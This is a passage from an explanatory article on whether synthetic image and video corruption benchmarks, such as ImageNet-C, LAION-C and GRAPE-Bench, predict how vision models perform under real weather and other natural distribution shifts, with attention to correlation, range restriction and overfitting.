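| Brightness with altered contrast | 5.51 | Cloudy evening | −10.85 |

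Evening light is again the condition for which the synthetic test gives the wrong prediction. Simulating darkness would not have corrected it, because DROID-SLAM also had the lower error at every tested severity of the depth-aware low-light corruption.

Two correct predictions out of three are weak evidence that the other proxies work. All three synthetic tests favoured DROID-SLAM, so always choosing DROID-SLAM without testing would have been right just as often. Each real condition is also a single drive on its own route, and the better tracker already varied by route on clean video, so the evening result could be due to the road rather than the light.

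The study also shows that a higher severity level, which changes the image more, does not necessarily make the test harder. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 111.9 to 87.9 metres as simulated rain went from severity 1 to severity 5. Agnihotri and colleagues used only severity 3, so their correlations might be different at another level.

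## Video questions under real and simulated weather

The street-scene study did not determine how much of its correlations came from the models' general quality. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the scores of 23 vision-language models under both simulated and real weather, so readers can calculate this for those models. The models take a video and a written question and reply in words. All are open-weight, meaning that their developers have published the trained networks, and they range from 0.8 billion to 125 billion parameters.

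The synthetic set has 10,841 video samples and twelve corruptions, each at one fixed strength. Simulated rain, snow, night and fog are applied to videos of traffic accidents, and the other eight corruptions, such as blur, a wet lens and damaged video data, to scenes of daily life. The real set has 572 driving videos: 190 in rain, 153 at night, 109 in snow, 100 in fog and 20 in other conditions. Every video in both sets has three multiple-choice questions, ranging from basic (did the car stop for a red light?) to demanding (how many vehicles passed, and in what order?). A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

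### Three pairs of models that change places

The table shows how many points the first model in each pair leads the second by. A negative number means that it trails.

| Pair | Videos | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-31B and Cosmos-Reason2-32B | Synthetic | +5.6 | +3.4 | +6.9 | +7.0 |
| | Real | −7.4 | −5.2 | −7.0 | −5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-38B and Cosmos-Reason2-32B | Synthetic | +4.7 | +3.2 | +3.5 | +6.0 |
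| | Real | −7.5 | −6.4 | −6.8 | −5.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5-8B and Cosmos-Reason2-8B | Synthetic | +3.5 | +3.7 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| | Real | −6.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.0 |

In all three pairs, the model that does better in every simulated condition does worse in every real one. Choosing Gemma over Cosmos for a car based on the synthetic test would mean about 6 more wrong answers per 100 questions in real bad weather.

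Chance can't explain most of these differences. Each synthetic driving condition has 2,250 questions, so the standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 1.4 points. The real set has 1,716 questions in all. Only MiniCPM's half-point lead in synthetic fog could easily be due to chance.

### The correlation is still 0.87

He and colleagues don't report correlations between the two sets. The coefficients below are new calculations from their published scores.

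| Synthetic score | Pearson's $r$ with the overall real score | Spearman's $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve corruptions | 0.870 | 0.851 |
| The four driving corruptions | 0.863 | 0.874 |

Spearman's coefficient is about as high as Pearson's, so the correlation is not due to a few extreme scores. If the 23 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval for 0.870 would be 0.71 to 0.94. The true interval is wider because ten of the models are versions of Qwen and the two Cosmos models are also built on Qwen.

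These correlations are higher than the 0.759 for street scenes, but the simulated weather contributes very little to them. Scores on daily-life videos with no driving, under eight corruptions such as blur and heavy compression, also correlate at 0.87 with the real driving score. They predict how models handle real snowy roads as well as scores on road videos with simulated snow do.

Matching the corruption to the real condition doesn't seem to help for these models either, a question the street-scene study left open. The sixteen pairings of four synthetic and four real driving conditions all have correlations between about 0.79 and 0.87. Synthetic snow correlates at 0.86 with both real snow and real fog. Synthetic night predicts real night (0.82) no better than synthetic rain does. Fog is the only condition that its matching corruption predicts best, and the lead over synthetic snow (0.87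 against 0.86) is far too small to mean anything.

The likely reason is that corruption hardly changes how the models compare. Corrupting the synthetic set's videos lowers the 23 models' scores by 7.8 to 11.4 points, a narrow range compared with the 25 points between the best model and the worst. Adding each model's loss back to its score gives its accuracy on the clean versions of the same videos. This clean accuracy correlates at 0.994 with the corrupted score and at 0.880 with the real score, and the second correlation is slightly higher than the one between corrupted and real scores. The partial correlation between corrupted and real scores, holding clean accuracy constant, is −0.08, with an interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.35. So there is no sign that corrupted scores help predict real scores beyond what clean accuracy already predicts, although 23 models are too few to rule out a moderate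 effect.

### How a high correlation hides reversals

A correlation of 0.87 describes the whole field, from a model that gets 55% of the synthetic questions right to models that get 80%. Most pairs of models in such a field are far apart, and nearly any sensible test puts them in the right order. The table sorts all pairs by the gap between their overall synthetic scores. (Two models tie exactly, which leaves 252 pairs.)

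| Gap on the synthetic test | Pairs | Pairs in the opposite order on real videos | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 points | 47 | 18 | 38% |
| More than 3, up to 6 points | 58 | 16 | 28% |
| More than 6 points | 147 | 6 | 4% |

Over half the pairs are in the last row, where the synthetic test is almost always right, and these pairs keep the correlation high. But choosing between a model with 0.8 billion parameters and one with 27 billion doesn't require a benchmark. Buyers usually compare models of similar size and quality, and for pairs within 3 points of each other the synthetic test is wrong almost two times in five, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

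Someone choosing a model could plausibly shortlist the seven that score between 70% and 76% on the synthetic set. Among these seven, synthetic and real scores have a correlation of only 0.37. Qwen3.8-27B ranks first of the seven on both sets, but Gemma falls from second on the synthetic set to fifth on real videos, and Cosmos-Reason2-32B rises from fifth to second.

Nothing special has to happen within the shortlist to produce such a fall. Suppose the points scatter around the fitted line equally widely everywhere, and someone selects models whose synthetic scores have only a fraction $k$ of the original standard deviation. The correlation among the selected models should then be about

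$$r' = \frac{r\,k}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2k^2}}$$

The standard deviation is 7.2 points for all 23 models and 2.3 for the seven, so $k$ is about 0.31. With $r = 0.87$, the formula gives just under 0.5. The observed 0.37 is compatible with that, since an estimate from seven models is very imprecise. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Conversely, adding some very weak models to the comparison can raise a benchmark's correlation.

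*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) studied ten tools for measuring bias in language models. When it added six weaker models to the ten leading ones, several tools became more consistent with themselves, as range restriction would predict, but they still didn't agree with one another on the ranking. A high correlation across a wide range of models is therefore some evidence that two tests measure something in common, but it doesn't show that they agree on close comparisons.

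A more useful figure for a buyer is the smallest difference between models that a test can reliably detect. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) propose such a figure for a related problem, in which developers replace a long benchmark with a small sample of its questions. They sort pairs of models by the difference in their scores on the full benchmark, then find the smallest difference at which the sample picks the better model at least 80% of the time. On one benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, a sample of ten questions could reach a high rank correlation with the full test, but no method of choosing the ten picked the better of two models 2 points apart more than 65% of the time.

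By the same 80% standard, the synthetic test in the table above fails for pairs up to 6 points apart (72% correct between 3 and 6 points) and easily passes for pairs further apart. Yauney and colleagues can make their test more reliable by sampling more questions, because their sample comes from the benchmark it stands in for. But adding more synthetic questions would only measure the synthetic score more precisely, without bringing it closer to the real one.

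### Is simulated weather to blame?

He et al. warn that the two sets also differ in their scenes and questions, so the reversals reflect a broader shift. The reversals therefore don't prove that simulated rain is a bad imitation of real rain. The paper's scores suggest that these differences matter a great deal.

Gemma leads Cosmos-Reason2-32B by an average of 5.7 points over the four synthetic driving conditions. It already leads by 3.1 points on the clean versions of the same videos, so more than half of its advantage does not come from the simulated weather. MiniCPM leads the smaller Cosmos model by 2.5 points on corrupted videos and 1.9 on clean ones. InternVL3.5-38B's lead over the larger Cosmos model comes mostly from the corruptions, since it is under a point on clean videos and 4.4 points on corrupted ones.

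NVIDIA made Cosmos-Reason2-8B by training Qwen3-VL-8B further for robots and vehicles, according to the *Cosmos-Reason2-8B* model card. He et al. tested both models. The extra training lowered the overall score on the synthetic test from 70.2% to 67.1% and raised the score on the real one from 71.7% to 76.0%. On the accident videos, the Cosmos model is about 3 points worse than Qwen3-VL-8B whether or not the videos are corrupted, so a test on the clean accident videos would have been just as misleading as the test in simulated weather.

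Familiarity with ordinary driving is a plausible reason for the gain on real videos. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2-32B* card lists a self-driving dataset among the training data and reports that the average score on three self-driving tests rose from 48.1 for the parent model to 70.2. According to the card, NVIDIA trained and evaluated the model on the same datasets, so gains of that size may not extend to other roads. Familiarity also doesn't explain why the training didn't help with the accident videos, and the Cosmos models are in only 11 of the 40 pairs that change order.

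More of the reversals involve eight models (Gemma, MiniCPM, four versions of InternVL3.5 and two of Ovis2.5) that received at most 32 frames per video, while the others sampled frames at a fixed rate. All eight score between 2.4 and 4.5 points lower on real videos than a line fitted to the 23 models predicts. In 27 of the 40 reversals, one of these eight loses its lead to a model outside the group, and no outside model loses its lead to one of the eight. The number of frames can't be the whole reason, because VITA-1.5 processes at most 16 and lies slightly above the line. Image size might matter, since InternVL and MiniCPM received each frame shrunk to 448 pixels, which could erase a distant traffic light. Or the four model families may have something else in common. Running all the models on identical frames would help separate these explanations.

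The questions can also make bad weather look easy. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that all the models it tested did better on night scenes than on clear days. The paper suggests that they were exploiting predictable answers, since the right answer to whether the driver should use headlights or slow down at night is usually yes. In GRAPE-Bench, the 23 models average 80% in real fog and 69% in real rain, but score about the same in simulated fog (64%) and simulated rain (63%). Real fog is unlikely to be that much easier to see through than real rain, so the foggy videos probably have simpler scenes or easier questions.

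Unlike the street scenes in ACDC, the benchmark's real-weather videos have no matching clear-weather versions. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy models lose in real weather, and its synthetic scores can't serve as estimates of that loss.

### Training on the synthetic set

The comparison of finished models suggests that the corruptions are of little use for choosing among similar models, but they could still help improve one. He et al. fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 30,924 questions about the corrupted videos. They held back other synthetic videos for validation and used the real set only for testing.

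Fine-tuning for one pass through the questions raised accuracy on the real videos from 76.7% to 81.1%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy rose in all four conditions, by 5.5 points in rain, 4.5 at night, 4.1 in snow and 2.8 in fog. The fine-tuned model is slightly more accurate on the real set than Qwen3.6-27B, which is three times its size. Another variant writes out its reasoning, and during training a copy of the model that saw the clean video and the correct answer graded each step. This variant's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 80.4%.

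This is good evidence that training on synthetic videos can help in real weather, but not that the corruptions caused the improvement. Two details suggest that the model may have learned mainly how to answer this style of question about traffic. Accuracy on the easier questions made most of its gains within the first 3,000 training questions, and the part of the network that turns pictures into numbers was frozen throughout, so it could not have learned to compensate for rain. The missing control is a model trained on the same questions with the clean videos, which would be easy to run because the benchmark already contains those videos.

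Training harder on the synthetic set eventually hurt the network's performance. The team varied the number of passes over the set and the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network.

| Learning rate | Passes | Synthetic validation accuracy | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.5 | 85.7 | 77.8 |
| 0.0003 | 2 | 87.4 | 75.0 |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 87.3 | 81.8 |

At the high learning rate, longer training gained 1.7 points on the synthetic videos but lost 2.8 on the real ones, leaving the model worse than before any fine-tuning. He and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns details that hold only in the synthetic set, such as how the simulated rain looks or how the question generator words its wrong answers. Early in training, the model improves its synthetic score fastest by learning things that are also true of real driving. After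 that, further gains come increasingly from peculiarities of the synthetic set.

A correlation across finished models can't warn a developer about this. Among the 23 models, an extra point on the synthetic set goes with about 0.8 points on the real one. Nobody had optimised those models for this benchmark, so they differ mostly in general ability, which helps on both sets. Once a developer trains on the proxy, the score can rise for reasons that have no counterpart on a real road, and the old relationship no longer applies. (This is a case of what economists call Goodhart's law.)

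The last two rows of the table are more worrying for anyone who selects models by a synthetic score. The two networks differ by 0.1 points on the synthetic videos and by 6.8 on the real ones. The validation set has only 897 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, which is too large to separate the two networks. A developer who chose the one with the higher score would get the network that is much worse on real videos. Even a small set of real validation videos would probably have revealed a gap that large.

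Other tasks show similar effects. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4-31B on computer-generated pictures of crops to estimate quantities such as the number of plants. The model improved modestly on generated pictures and got worse on real ones. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained first on simulated fog and then on real images. At the usual learning rate for the second stage, they retained behavior learned from the simulation that lowered their scores on real images. Raising that rate tenfold reduced the problem, and the best result beat training on real images alone by about 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The high learning rate helped because it was applied to real images, whereas in GRAPE-Bench it pushed the model further toward synthetic ones.

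## Models that have already seen the corruptions in training

Most of the correlations so far come from classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose training images contain little of the corruption that ImageNet-C adds. Many current vision models are trained on images scraped from the web, where blurry, grainy and heavily compressed images are common. For these models, a good ImageNet-C score may only reflect training on similar corruptions, not an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

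Training on a small number of corrupted images can greatly raise a model's score on that corruption. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a network trained only on sharp pictures scored about 20% on strongly blurred ones. Blurring 10–20% of the training pictures raised that to above 80%. But the same program produced the training and test blur, and blur on the web is much more varied.

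The most direct test for web-trained models would be to remove every blurred picture from a web dataset and train again. The closest experiment removed artistic renditions instead. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used CLIP, OpenAI's method for training a network to match pictures with their captions. It trained one model on 57 million natural photographs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures, and another on a random LAION sample of the same size. The first model labelled 17.8% of renditions correctly and the second 39.6%, though the first was slightly better on natural photographs. A model trained with renditions in place of 13 million of the natural photographs labelled 40.8% of renditions correctly. So more than half of the second model's accuracy on renditions came from training on renditions.

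An earlier study by some of the same researchers seemed to show the opposite. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed 8.3 million training pictures that closely resembled images in ImageNet-Sketch, and accuracy on that set fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. The drop was so small because, as the 2024 study found, at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures were renditions even after the earlier team had removed lookalikes for six test sets. Removing near-copies of the test images leaves other pictures in the same style, and it would probably leave other blurred pictures too.

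### Web-trained models on synthetic and natural tests

In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) tested 16 models on both kinds of shift. Half the models had trained on captioned pictures. The table shows the accuracies, in percent, of five of the 16.

| Model | Captions in training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
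| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | No | 88.3 | 83.9 | 68.5 | 74.7 |
| ViT-L/16 | No | 85.2 | 75.3 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Yes | 76.2 | 61.0 | 67.7 | 87.7 |
| ResNet-34 | No | 73.3 | 42.4 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Yes | 63.3 | 44.3 | 44.0 | 69.3 |

ResNet-34 and the smaller CLIP model have nearly the same ImageNet-C score, but CLIP is 33 points more accurate on ImageNet-R. This pattern holds for the other models too. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R is 0.94 for the eight models without captions and 0.86 for the eight with them, but only 0.70 for all 16 together. The four models that trained on about 400 million captioned pictures score 32 to 37 points higher on ImageNet-R than a line fitted to the models without captions predicts. Someone who had learned the relationship from the older kind of model would have badly underestimated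 them. (The high correlations within each group owe a lot to clean accuracy, which runs from 35% to 88%.)

Training on web images did not make CLIP especially good on ImageNet-C. The larger CLIP model trails ViT-L/16 by 9 points on clean images and by 14 on corrupted ones. Noisy Student, whose training deliberately adds noise, does best on ImageNet-C, and Feuer and colleagues suggest that the noise may have helped. Deliberately exposing a model to corruptions may therefore help more than the exposure it happens to get from web images.

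Feuer and colleagues call a model robust if it keeps at least 90% of its clean accuracy under a group of shifts. The larger CLIP model kept 94% on the natural sets and 68% on the synthetic ones, and no model they tested reached 90% on the synthetic sets. The 94% is somewhat inflated because one of the natural sets, ImageNet-R, has only 200 classes, which makes it easier to pick the right one, and CLIP's accuracy is higher on that set than on ImageNet itself.

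### LAION-C

ImageNet-C's corruptions may no longer be new to models trained on web data, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six artificial distortions designed to be unfamiliar to them. Applying each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet validation pictures in 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and bottle, gives 131,040 test images. The team evaluated 58 vision models and also tested 19 people in a laboratory. Each person saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose a class.

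The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the five intensities.

| Distortion | What the program does | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels sideways | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short line segments | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
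| Geometric shapes | Covers it with up to 1,000 shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Covers it with up to 1,200 small pieces of other pictures | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |

The best models roughly match the best people on the first three distortions and easily beat them on the other three. Across all six, the best single model, EVA-G, averages 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best people and 47.0% for the average person. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, score 54.1% and 50.2%.

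Models and people also tend to get different pictures wrong, so they probably use different cues. At the highest intensity, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify the picture from what remains of the background. A high score at that intensity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized the object.

### How unfamiliar are the distortions?

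Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web pictures than ImageNet-C is. One is that they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found pictures that resemble them. Another is that models score much lower on LAION-C, although a test can be hard because it destroys information in the images rather than because its corruptions are new.

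The third kind is a measured distance, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. For each of two picture collections, one calculates the average feature list $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. Then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

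where $\text{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The FID is 0 if the two collections have the same average and covariance. Using features from a CLIP model, the team found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

This supports the claim that LAION-C is less typical of the web, but it can't show that such distortions are absent from training data. The FID compares the average and covariance of image features across whole collections. These would hardly change if one web picture in a thousand were a mosaic, yet a training set of 400 million pictures would then contain 400,000 mosaics. Part of the distance may also come from the content of the test pictures. The paper doesn't report an FID for the undistorted originals, which would show how much.

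A fine-tuning experiment gives better evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar to at least one model. The team took a large model pretrained on two billion LAION pictures and trained it further on ImageNet pictures with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on pictures with the strongest vertical-line distortion rose from 19% to 90%. The distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them, but the model had not yet learned to use it. The experiment also shows that LAION-C would quickly lose its purpose if developers trained on its distortions.

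Even artificial distortions may resemble something in a model's training. EVA learned partly by filling in hidden patches of images, and Li and colleagues suggest this may help it handle stickers and geometric shapes. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2 learned in a similar way and its large version scores 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

### What a saturated benchmark does to a correlation

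A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models of interest score close to its ceiling. Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C is becoming saturated and that LAION-C separates models better. For nine models pretrained on LAION, they report that scores have a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average standard deviation of about 10% on other common robustness tests.

The 27% probably overstates how much the models differ, because the team evaluated them at every intensity level and seems to have pooled the results. One model's accuracy on mosaics alone falls from 89% at the lowest intensity to 15% at the highest. Across the 16 vision models with published averages, the standard deviation of those averages is 17 points, and across the four of these pretrained on LAION it is only 10.

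A narrower spread of synthetic scores lowers the correlation through range restriction, as it did for the shortlist of video models. If the slope of the line and the scatter around it stay the same, then by the formula given there, halving the spread reduces a correlation of 0.8 to 0.55 and the share of variation that the line explains from 64% to 31%.

Those assumptions suit a comparison that leaves out the weaker models, whereas saturation compresses the scores of the models that remain. If it compressed them all evenly, the correlation wouldn't change, since Pearson's $r$ doesn't depend on scale. The correlation falls only if the useful differences shrink while something else doesn't, such as measurement error or a model's particular weakness on one corruption. The same formula then applies, but to the spread of the useful differences instead of the total spread. In the example, halving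 the useful differences would reduce the total spread of synthetic scores only to 72% of its original size, so the observed spread understates how much the useful differences have shrunk.

The five models with the highest ImageNet-C scores in Feuer and colleagues' study show how the assumptions can fail. Across all 16 models, ImageNet-C and ObjectNet scores have a correlation of 0.88. The top five have 40% of the full set's spread in ImageNet-C scores, so the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.60 among them. The actual correlation is 0.30, but it rises to 0.95 without the larger CLIP model. Five models are far too few for a reliable estimate, but in this sample the mixture of training methods lowered the correlation more than the narrower range did.

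ImageNet-C also still distinguishes models. Li and colleagues compared it with LAION-C on 40 models that all score at least 60% on ImageNet-C. They report a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.66 and call it moderate, but it means that the two benchmarks rank 83% of model pairs in the same order and 17% in the opposite order ($\tau$ is the difference between these shares). For normally distributed scores, it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.86. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), ImageNet-C separates four web-trained CLIP models of the same size more than ImageNet-R, a natural test, does. Their failure rates range from 13% to 26% on ImageNet-C at severity 3 and from 6% to 10% on ImageNet-R.

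### Corruptions that still cause errors

Some individual corruptions are much closer to saturation than others. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 49 kinds of alteration. The figures below are for the nine models that answered without written reasoning, on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding.

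Strong JPEG compression lowers the accuracy of the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models by less than one percentage point on average. At high severity, elastic distortion, which stretches the picture locally, reduces it by 23 to 29 points, and upsampling, a resizing operation, reduces it by 26 to 34. The models' accuracy is about 47 points higher with the picture than without it, and severe upsampling removes about two-thirds of that benefit.

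A corruption's severity level poorly predicts how much it lowers a model's score. Glass blur at its lowest level lowers scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening lowers them by 1.6. For the Qwen3-VL models, the loss from glass blur even shrinks as severity increases, from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points.

Familiarity could explain the result for JPEG, since compressed files are common on the web. Saxena and colleagues suggest another reason. Most of these models cut a picture into small patches before processing it, and distortions that move or blend fine detail may disrupt the patches more than a change of brightness does. Both explanations could be true, and the benchmark can't separate them because it doesn't control what the models trained on. Neither easily accounts for the results on noise, since severe shot noise lowers Qwen3-VL's score by about 5 points but lowers the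 scores of InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 by more than 12.

Turning the picture upside down lowers the score by 10.3 points, more than most high-severity corruptions do. Part of that drop may not reflect poor robustness, because flipping a picture can change the correct answer to a question about where something is.

These results don't show which corruptions predict natural robustness, because the benchmark has no natural test set.

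### Does LAION-C predict natural robustness?

The LAION-C paper and its appendix don't establish whether LAION-C scores predict robustness to natural distribution shifts. The paper evaluates nine models on other established robustness datasets but compares only how widely the scores spread. The only correlation it reports between LAION-C and another benchmark is with ImageNet-C.

Across the 16 vision models in the main results, the published LAION-C scores have a correlation of 0.95 with clean accuracy. LAION-C would therefore probably correlate strongly with any natural test that also follows clean accuracy, such as ImageNet-V2, but it would add little to a prediction made from clean accuracy alone.

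Comparing models with equal clean accuracy would be more informative. Three of the 16 have clean accuracies between 85.4% and 85.6%, but their LAION-C scores are 36.4%, 42.2% and 47.1%. The model pretrained on LAION scored lowest of the three, and one trained on ImageNet-21K scored highest. If the models within many such groups ranked in the same order on natural test sets as on LAION-C, then LAION-C would be measuring something useful that clean accuracy does not measure.

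Testing models on unfamiliar corruptions also conflicts with testing them on realistic ones. Someone choosing a model for foggy roads has no reason to mind if it works in fog because it trained on many foggy images. Simulated fog can still be a useful proxy for real fog in that case, because real fog in the training data could improve results on both. The proxy becomes misleading when training improves results on one much more than on the other, as when a developer trains on the simulated fog itself.

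LAION-C is instead meant to estimate how well a model performs under conditions nobody foresaw. Its distortions therefore have to be strange, which makes them unlikely substitutes for fog or darkness. They could still predict performance in those conditions, since obviously fake synthetic snow predicted results on real snowy streets well. Testing this would require running the same web-trained models on LAION-C, ImageNet-C and photographs of the real conditions, then checking which synthetic score improves on a prediction from clean accuracy alone.
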